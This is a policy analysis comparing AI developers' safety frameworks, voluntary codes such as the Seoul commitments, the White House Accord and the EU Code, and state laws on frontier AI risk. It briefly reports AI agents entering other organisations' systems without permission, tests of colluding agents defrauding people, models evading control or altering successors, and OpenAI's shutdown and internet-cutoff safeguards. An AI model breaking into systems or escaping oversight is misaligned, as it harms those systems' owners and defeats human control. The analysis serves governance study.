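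A product rated 4 needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. For a product rated 5, the rating Nvidia would give any frontier model, an independent committee such as its AI ethics committee must approve the assessment. Military or surveillance use can therefore trigger a review before release even if the model has no unusual abilities. But Nvidia's own staff may carry out that review, and a high rating does not by itself rule out a sale.

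Nvidia then scores individual hazards from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores range from 1 to 4, and scores for each of the other four factors range from 0.5 to 2. Harms score higher on these four if they last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. Gradual or cumulative harms get the lowest score for speed.

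Nvidia has not published a score for biased hiring, but its scale allows a rough estimate. A very common harm (4) that is permanent (2), gradual (0.5), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1) would score 4 × 2.5 × 2, or 20. On these assumptions, a disaster with a very low probability (1) would rank below biased hiring, because it could score at most 1 × 4 × 4, or 16, even if it were permanent, instantaneous, undetected and random.

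Nvidia's framework answers the complaint that gradual harms never count, but its measure of severity is questionable because it considers only how long a harm lasts and how quickly it starts. The formula leaves out the number of people harmed, so an event that permanently injured one person could score the same as one that killed a million. Simkin and colleagues say that relative scores are more useful than exact ones, but this omission distorts the relative scores too.

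Cohere limits its framework to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" and judges them in the setting where its customers work. For example, it rates the likelihood of someone using its models to create child sexual abuse material as low, because employers control what their staff do with company systems, but the severity as very high. It accepts that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

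Cohere also counts some refusals as harmful. In its example, a model that refused to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones would put some applicants at a disadvantage. This shows that a safeguard can itself discriminate, whereas companies that focus on catastrophic misuse usually treat mistaken refusals as an inconvenience to customers.

Cohere openly prioritises the risks that matter most to the companies that buy its models. Many of these companies have legal duties not to discriminate. When it announced the framework, Cohere said that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

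Nvidia may have chosen its approach because its models go into products such as robots and vehicles, where safety depends heavily on the setting and engineers already score hazards in similar ways. Nvidia also said in August 2025 that it was not developing any frontier models, which it defined as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, so a threshold for catastrophic abilities probably seemed less urgent there than at OpenAI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell one general-purpose model to millions of people and probably find it easier to define a few dangerous abilities than to rate every use.

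### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote a broader framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, as described on AI45Lab's website, covers four domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Systemic risks are harms that arise when widely used AI does not fit existing social, economic and institutional arrangements, and they could easily include rapid job loss.

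Shanghai AI Lab tests for fewer kinds of risk than its definitions cover. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion. None of these areas concerns jobs, privacy or discrimination.

The researchers sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model is suitable for routine use, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards, and developers should stop developing or deploying a red one until they have reduced the risk. No model reached the red zone in July 2025, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory therefore had a planned response to persuasion risks when OpenAI had just dropped the category.

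Collusion means several AI systems working together towards a harmful end. The laboratory tested whether groups of AI agents could cooperate to defraud people, for example by impersonating someone the victim trusts. It did not assign any model to a zone for this risk, because collusion depends on how systems interact as well as on what one model can do. A threshold for a single model might miss the danger entirely, for example if each of 50 agents did one part of a fraud that looked harmless on its own.

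In version 1.5 of its report, from February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab updated its results for five risk areas and left out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The framework's website still lists all seven areas, so the omission may only mean that the laboratory did not repeat those tests.

The institute was also testing other developers' models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. It could recommend that a developer halt a red model but could not require it. A research institute can add a risk to its list without losing sales, which may partly explain why its list is longer. Chinese policy may also have contributed, though both explanations are inferences. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report published in November, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 separates risks within the technology, risks in its use and "derivative" risks. This gives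 a laboratory in China a reason to consider more than catastrophic misuse. But the government has also paid growing attention to catastrophe. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the previous version of the framework went deeper into catastrophic risks and included a warning that extremists might learn about weapons from AI systems.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shanghai approach to models that anyone can download, where the developer cannot enforce a usage policy. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer for which the Future of Life Institute had found no public safety framework a year earlier.

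The developer of a downloadable model cannot close the account of someone who misuses it. Users can also remove the labels that identify text or images as AI-generated, which makes deceptive campaigns cheaper to run. If many products depend on the same model, a bias in it can spread to all of them, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. The developer therefore has only until release to address the harms that other companies leave to their usage policies.

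Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave systemic risks off their list. They found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes these risks worse than releasing it in other ways, and plan to add them if such evidence appears. This reasoning suits a document about open release, but it excludes even very large harms if open and closed models cause them equally.

### A short list or a broad one

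Anthropic (2026) defends the short list by saying it wants its policy to concentrate on the most important measures against the worst risks, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it set a high threshold for severe harm. Each extra risk needs its own tests, safeguards and specialists, and senior staff have limited time to decide whether a model is safe. Many of the omitted harms are also easier to remedy than an epidemic.

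*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* argues that analysis of frontier AI should cover crime, the reliability of information, critical systems, and social and structural risks as well as catastrophes. Cohere also wanted to give other harms more weight, but by moving attention away from catastrophic thresholds. It complained in 2025 that research on biological risk looked mainly at access to information, ignored the other steps in an attack and did not systematically compare AI with the internet.

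Later evidence supports only part of Cohere's case. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in 2026, compared 2025 models with the internet and found that the models gave novices no clear benefit. But "speculative" no longer fairly describes cyber risk, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company and Astra has found unknown flaws in well-protected software.

The case for a wider list is stronger, because harm spread over many small cases can fall outside a framework entirely. In the hiring example, if each lost interview cost the applicant an average of $20,000, the total would be $2 billion. That loss would be spread over thousands of employers, so it would not reach a minimum that applies to a single incident.

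Discrimination law covers those cases, as supporters of a short list can point out, but it is usually enforced after the harm, against the employer, and only if somebody can show what went wrong. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee warns that automated decision systems often learn from unrepresentative or biased data and reach conclusions that people cannot explain, and it calls the possible effects on employment, housing, healthcare and criminal justice "devastating". The analysis covers automated decisions in general, many of which do not involve frontier models, but an applicant rejected with a chatbot's help has the same difficulty showing what went wrong.

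Other laws also protect people unevenly. They are strong on child sexual abuse material, which is illegal in most countries, but much weaker on job loss, since an employer who replaces staff with AI may break no law. Legislators draw on the companies' frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues point out. If companies omit a harm because they expect the law to cover it, new AI laws may omit it too.

The argument for focus is a good reason not to give every harm a threshold that can halt development, but a weaker reason to release a model without any minimum standard for bias, which developers can measure beforehand. A company could set that standard in a separate policy and assign the work to different staff, so that its biosecurity team lost no time. This would do little about job loss, which no test before release can predict.

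## What the voluntary codes ask of signatories

AI developers have signed three main codes on frontier risks, which differ most in who decides which risks count. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 let each company decide. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, gives a few examples of risks. The EU Code, published in July 2025, is the only one that has a fixed list of risks and the only one backed by law.

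| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at first, 20 by February 2025 | 6 | 22 in September 2026 |
| Risks | Each company chooses | Cyber, biological and chemical threats as examples, plus models that hack unintentionally | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies |
| When a company must hold back | If it cannot keep a risk below its own thresholds | No stated condition | If it judges a risk unacceptable |
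| Outside checks | Each company explains its own arrangements, if any | An independent auditor or evaluator | The EU's AI Office and, in most cases, independent evaluators |
| Consequence of a breach | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Possible investigation and fine under the AI Act |

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on May 21, 2024. The first signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

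Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not list those risks. Signatories agree to set thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples. They can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use it. OpenAI's capability levels and Nvidia's scores for different uses both fit that description.

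Companies with very different priorities could therefore sign the same text. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, praised the agreement for the "red lines" beyond which AI development would endanger public safety. Anna Makanju of OpenAI thought the agreement would spread practices like her company's existing Preparedness Framework.

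In their strongest commitment, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitment has no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead, but OpenAI and Anthropic both later added clauses about competitors to their own frameworks.

It is hard to say whether either company broke the Seoul promise by doing this. The signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they publicly explained the changes, and each company sets the thresholds that trigger the promise. A company that no longer wants to stop at a threshold can change it and give its reasons, though the commitments make the change harder to hide.

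No outside body checks whether signatories comply, and they face no penalty if they don't. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", governments, researchers or the public take part in assessing their models. METR found in December 2025 that Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework, ten months after the deadline for most of them. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

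The commitments still seem to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the summit opened, and nine more companies had published one by December 2025. Some of the nine might have done so anyway, because customers and legislators were asking similar questions, but a public promise with a deadline probably led them to publish sooner.

### The White House Accord

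President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the Seoul commitments, did not sign. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

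The monitoring covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The word "like" allows for other risks, but the companies don't commit to monitoring them. The companies also promise to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems when nobody intended it. They made this promise after incidents of their own. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

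The Accord may not bind companies more than the Seoul commitments do. It has stricter checks, because a signatory must use an outside auditor, whereas under the Seoul commitments it only had to explain whether outsiders were involved. But the Accord has no thresholds and no promise to stop. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring was failing, the company would have to fix it but could keep training and selling the model in the meantime.

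The value of the audits will also depend on details the companies have yet to settle. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government has not appointed a common auditor or specified a testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they do, a company could keep its promise whether its auditor spends months trying to defeat its safeguards or only reviews paperwork.

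The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The named risks are similar to those most signatories already track. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the Accord requires Anthropic only to monitor its models for such risks.

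### The four risks in the EU Code

The EU Code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimated that the third chapter applied to 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

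Every signatory with such a model must assess four specified systemic risks:

1. CBRN: the model makes it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or makes accidents with such materials more likely.
2. Cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems.
3. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
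4. Harmful manipulation: the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The EU Code gives all four risks the same status, but few companies' own frameworks do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI committed to assessing manipulation when they signed the Code, although none of them had its own manipulation threshold. This is the clearest evidence that companies will sign a code covering a risk they have not prioritised.

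A signatory must also look for systemic risks that are not on the list. It starts with possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decides which count as systemic for its model. Under the AI Act's narrow definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market or on the public, and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.

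Biased hiring shows how much judgment this leaves to the company. A bias in one popular model could spread to thousands of employers and affect a fundamental right. But much weaker models can be just as biased, so a company could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and stop considering it. Another company might argue that employers trust advanced models with more decisions, which makes the bias more dangerous. Both could claim to have followed the process. Companies do not have this choice for the four specified risks.

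### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Under the Code's first commitment, signatories must adopt a framework for keeping systemic risks "acceptable", put it into practice and keep it up to date. Like the Seoul signatories, they decide for themselves what is acceptable.

However, the EU Code limits how they make that decision. For each specified risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It may use other criteria only for risks that aren't specified, and only if tiers don't suit those risks. It must then judge the risk in each tier, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail.

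The requirement for an unreached tier may already mean that OpenAI has to add a fourth cyber tier. The top cyber tier in its May 2026 compliance framework is worded almost identically to the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and Astra reached that level in September. OpenAI would use a fourth tier to describe what it thinks could come next and how it would respond.

If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict access, withdraw the model or decline to release it, and it must then assess the risk again. OpenAI has accordingly made it a rule not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI also records why it considers a model acceptable and what might make that reasoning outdated.

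Signatories are expected to use methods at least as good as the state of the art. According to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they can use less advanced methods only if those are enough to rule out a systemic risk conclusively. The duty therefore becomes stricter as testing improves, without any change to the text. This is less helpful for manipulation, because researchers still disagree about what a good test is.

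### What companies must report

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, the report describes the systemic risks the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them. The public may see much less, because companies can publish a summary that leaves out sensitive details.

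The company must also keep the report current. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not update one if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. It will also revise a report if a serious incident, much wider use of the model, or another development seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

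Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. A company has two days to report one that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days if a model is involved in a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company could therefore have to report a large case of discrimination even if it had decided beforehand that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

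### The law behind the Code

The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the provider signs the EU Code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the Code's drafting call it "a voluntary tool" for meeting those duties. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

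The European Commission promised companies that sign the Code that it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. It said this would make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork. A company that doesn't sign can choose its own methods, but it has to persuade the AI Office that they are good enough.

The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the AI Act, not for breaching the EU Code itself. A signatory could therefore argue that it met the Act's requirements despite departing from the Code, but a company that had told the Commission to judge it by the Code would find this difficult to argue.

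The duties on providers took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

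The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

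Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code days before the Commission's powers took effect. Those powers will have little effect if the Commission lacks the staff to use them, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism in Europe that it was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

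### Who signed and who refused

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The 21 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gave a higher number in August 2025, but the large developers it named were all still on the list a year later. Many of the smaller signatories have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

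Mistral AI had also signed the Seoul commitments but, by METR's count, had not published the framework it promised there. If it has a model with systemic risk, it now has to give the AI Office a framework. It could ignore the Seoul promise and face some embarrassment, but it may find this requirement much harder to ignore.

Meta refused to sign the Code, though it still has to comply with the AI Act. Newswav reported that the company believed the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act. These objections concerned the Code in general rather than any of the four risks. Meta had signed in Seoul and would later sign the White House Accord, neither of which gives a regulator any power over the company.

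xAI announced on July 31, 2025, that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter alone. "xAI supports AI safety", the company declared in the statement quoted by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and must show that it meets the Act's requirements on those subjects by other means.

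xAI's choice seems to fit only partly with the claim that companies sign what they already prioritise. It accepted the chapter on severe risks and rejected the two that would have made it reveal more about its models and change how it handled copyrighted material. But companies have to sign a chapter as a whole, so xAI also accepted the duty on manipulation, which METR did not list among the risks in its framework. Combining several risks in one chapter may get companies to accept a risk they would not have chosen separately.

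Nvidia and the Chinese developers that joined the Seoul commitments are also missing from the Commission's list. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, so it may not have needed to sign.

### How the list of risks changed

The EU Code went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and its list of required risks got shorter. The first draft listed six. The table compares that list with those in the third draft and the final text.

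| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required, as a separate risk | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
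| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Optional | For the company to consider when it looks for other risks |

The drafters warned throughout that the text could change. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) noted that even unchanged passages might not be permanent, because the drafters might not have dealt with them yet. They also simplified the safety chapter. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final Code has 10, but some of the 16 survive as parts of broader commitments.

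In the first draft of the Code, the concern about automated AI research was that it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable results. The final text still mentions models that create or improve AI systems on their own, as one possible source of loss of control. A signatory therefore has to consider a model that secretly alters its successor. The signatory's obligations are less clear for a model that doubles the pace of research while people remain fully in charge, which is the situation Anthropic wrote its threshold to detect.

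Discrimination lost more, going from a risk that every signatory had to assess to one that companies could choose to consider. Most other threats to fundamental rights, such as loss of privacy, were never on the required list. The final Code strengthened their position in one way, by requiring signatories to search for other risks, but a signatory can complete that search without finding any.

The best legal argument for the change is that the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and biased decisions also occur with less advanced ones. But the definition expressly includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list by limiting it to harms that depend on a model's advanced abilities or wide reach.

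Another argument is that the Act deals with biased hiring elsewhere. It treats AI recruitment systems as high-risk and places separate duties on the companies that build and use them. When the drafters removed discrimination from the required list, those duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027. For more than two years after the final Code appeared, neither the required list nor the high-risk rules would make anyone check a frontier model for hiring bias.

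Manipulation stayed on the list even though another part of the Act has banned certain manipulative and deceptive uses of AI since February 2025. Coverage by other rules therefore cannot fully explain why discrimination was treated differently.

### California and New York

Two American states have made safety frameworks compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: a model giving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework for these risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers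 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Neither law requires developers to assess manipulation or discrimination.

### Two documents for one company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to these rules by writing a second framework and keeping the first for their own priorities. OpenAI published its second, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026. It is both the framework California requires and a public summary of the one OpenAI needs under the EU Code.

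OpenAI's definition of loss of control draws on both sets of rules. The inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" comes from the EU Code, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it comes from the Californian law. OpenAI almost certainly included manipulation because of the EU Code, since it had removed manipulation from the Preparedness Framework and California doesn't require it.

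OpenAI's treatment of manipulation may fall short of that Code, though. Signatories must define tiers for each specified risk, and OpenAI's public document defines none for manipulation. The full version that the AI Office receives may include them. If it doesn't, OpenAI has named the risk but not done what the Code requires, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them, and it sets tiers for evaluating models against these risks. Its list of risks closely follows the law's and is in some ways broader than that of Anthropic's voluntary policy, whose current version has no threshold for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons.

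Anthropic did not include manipulation among the risks it announced, although it intended the document for use under SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" and had signed the whole EU Code. This doesn't show that Anthropic has neglected its European duties, because the announcement came more than seven months before the Commission could enforce them, and Anthropic could assess manipulation in documents that only the AI Office sees. But it is harder for the public to check Anthropic's approach to manipulation than its approach to cyberattacks.

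For both OpenAI and Anthropic, the risks listed in a public document depend more on the rules it was written for than on the company's own ranking of dangers. OpenAI added a risk it had earlier dismissed, and Anthropic set tiers for a risk that has no threshold in its own policy. But a company that lists more risks does not necessarily work on all of them equally seriously, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows.

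Anthropic lists fewer risks when it proposes rules itself. In the same announcement, it called for a federal transparency law under which developers would publish how they manage serious risks. Its examples were CBRN weapons and "misaligned model autonomy". It did not mention cyberattacks, which its new compliance framework covered, or manipulation, which it had agreed to assess in Europe.

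## Why priorities limit what companies will sign

The voluntary codes are mostly firm where companies were firm already. Seoul signatories promise to stop only at thresholds they set themselves, and the White House Accord names risks that most of its signatories already tracked. The following argument would explain this:

1. A company signs a code only if signing costs it less than staying out.
2. A clause binds a company firmly only if it names an observable trigger and a required response.
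3. Companies have triggers and responses mainly for the risks they already track.

If these premises are true, a code's firm clauses will mostly cover the risks that companies already track. Companies will agree only to assess, document and consider other risks.

Suppose drafters propose two clauses. The biological clause requires a company to have classifiers in place before it releases a model that gives novices significant help with a known biological weapon. The persuasion clause requires it to withhold a model that changes more than a set share of people's minds in a controlled trial. Anthropic and OpenAI already do roughly what the biological clause requires. To accept the persuasion clause, they would have to run the trials, agree on the share and risk delaying a product over a harm for which neither has a threshold. They would probably sign the biological clause and ask the drafters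 to replace the persuasion clause with a duty to study manipulation.

The argument also assumes that drafters would rather weaken a clause than lose a signatory, but the EU Code's drafters kept terms that Meta refused to accept.

### The cost of staying out

The first premise is hard to deny if "cost" includes money, reputation and legal risk. But the consequences of not signing vary greatly between codes. A company that ignored the Seoul commitments risked some bad publicity, so a very demanding text would probably have attracted few signatures. A company that refuses to sign the EU Code still has to comply with the AI Act.

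Suppose following the EU Code would cost a company €30 million a year, including €5 million for manipulation, which it considers a minor risk. If it refuses to sign, it must find its own way to comply with the Act, which costs €25 million, and it faces extra legal uncertainty that it values at €10 million. Signing is €5 million cheaper, so the company signs and accepts the duty on manipulation. A similar calculation may explain why Microsoft, Amazon and others signed without having a manipulation threshold. Meta faced the same law and refused, so companies evidently value these costs differently.

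Public pressure can also push companies to sign, though its effect is harder to measure. Six companies signed the White House Accord less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A large developer that refused would have had to explain its decision to its customers and the president.

Cost also explains some of Anthropic's promises better than priority does. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had introduced its ASL-3 protections on its own and at reasonable cost. It doubted it could do the same at stricter levels, and cited RAND's view that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible". Anthropic now promises the ASL-3 protections unconditionally and only recommends much stronger security to the industry, although both are meant to prevent catastrophes that it ranks among the worst.

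### Duties without thresholds

Some commitments don't depend on a capability threshold. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders can also spot a missed deadline more easily than they can judge whether a model gives novices "significant" help.

If defenders of the premise count the breach or the reporting date as the trigger and the report as the response, then a code could bind companies firmly on almost any risk, including discrimination, by requiring regular reports on it.

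Reporting duties do less to limit what a company may do with a dangerous model. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises either to maintain safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to report the change. It also says it "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. The company could therefore weaken a safeguard and still keep its promise if it made that attempt and disclosed the change. The premise is more plausible if it covers only clauses that limit how a company builds or releases a model.

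Even for those clauses, a trigger and a response may not be enough. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model before releasing it, but the company's leadership decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it treats the level of assurance, which is how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

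Triggers have also been harder to observe than companies hoped. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", even for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution. A code could require the same by making uncertainty the trigger, but companies would then have to pay for safeguards that some of their models might not need.

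### Which list came first

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because companies usually track a risk by setting a threshold and a response. It supports the argument only if companies first decide which risks to track and then sign codes that match those decisions.

Codes and laws can change those lists. The EU Code almost certainly led OpenAI to list manipulation again, but OpenAI published no tiers for it, so the Code changed which risks OpenAI names more than what it commits to do. California's law probably had a stronger effect on Anthropic, whose compliance framework sets tiers for cyberattacks. Google added its manipulation threshold two months after the final EU Code was published. The Code may have encouraged this, although Google was already studying manipulation.

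Companies also create triggers after something goes wrong. On November 18, 2026, after a series of incidents with its own agents, OpenAI published safeguards for models in training, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. These safeguards set clear triggers and responses for loss of control, which OpenAI's safety framework does not track.

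If companies' priorities had determined what the EU Code requires, the risks with the most company thresholds should have the firmest place in it. The table roughly compares the two, using the same nine companies as before. Most of the counts come from frameworks published or revised after the Code.

| Risk | Companies with a threshold, out of nine | Place in the final EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 | Required |
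| Cyberattacks | 6 | Required |
| Automated AI research | 5 | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | 3 | Required |
| Manipulation | 1 | Required |
| Discrimination | 0 | Optional |

Weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination fit the argument. Automated research does not, because it lost its separate place in the Code even though most of these companies have a threshold for it. Manipulation fits even less well, because the drafters required companies to address it even though apparently none of the nine had a threshold for it when the Code was finished in July 2025. OpenAI had removed its manipulation threshold, and Google had not yet introduced one.

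### A common cause

Companies and drafters may also agree because they listened to the same people. OpenAI draws on outside experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum when it decides which risks to track. Google refers readers of its framework to British government guidance on frontier AI safety, material from METR, and documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Forum. Governments had banned biological weapons decades before the first AI safety framework, so a code drafted without help from AI companies would very probably have included the risk of such weapons.

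How to get a code to cover more risks depends on why its list of risks resembles companies' lists. If companies' lists limit what codes can require, drafters must first persuade companies to track a risk. If both lists follow expert and government opinion, drafters may do better to build a consensus among biologists, security agencies or civil rights lawyers, which companies may then follow. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Expert opinion can explain why everyone lists biological weapons, but not why Anthropic promises more about these weapons than about automated research.

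### Industry influence on the EU Code

The best-documented way companies influenced the EU Code was by setting an example with their own safety policies. Anthropic claims that the principles behind its policy and similar policies "helped to inform" early AI policy, including the Code and the laws of California and New York. It counts this as a success because it had hoped from the start that voluntary standards would shape legislation. GovAI's researchers, who do not work for Anthropic, agree about this influence.

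This influence is strongest on the Code's form. Signatories must write a framework, define capability tiers and describe their safeguards, much as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did before the Code existed. A drafter could use the same form but list different risks.

It is less clear whether industry pressure shortened the list. Fortune reported in April 2025 that a European text connected with the AI Act had changed testing for disinformation that could undermine democracy from mandatory to "a voluntary consideration". The text was probably the third draft of the Code, published in March 2025. Manipulation remained on that draft's required list, so the change most likely concerned wider risks to democracy.

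Companies had an interest in a shorter list, but the AI Act's narrow definition of systemic risk also gave the drafters a legal reason to shorten it. Lobbying may therefore have caused the change, but the change alone does not prove that it did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company may give a risk top priority and still promise to do less about it if its competitors do less. The table compares how four companies take competitors into account. Meta's entry describes its framework as of December 2025.

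| Company | What rivals do | How this affects the company's promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards for that type of capability |
| Anthropic | Fall far behind, or adopt strong safeguards | It will delay its own models if necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Offer similarly capable public models with few safeguards | It may judge the added risk of its own release to be low |
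| Meta | Already make the same harm possible | Its model may not "uniquely enable" the harm, so it may not reach the threshold |

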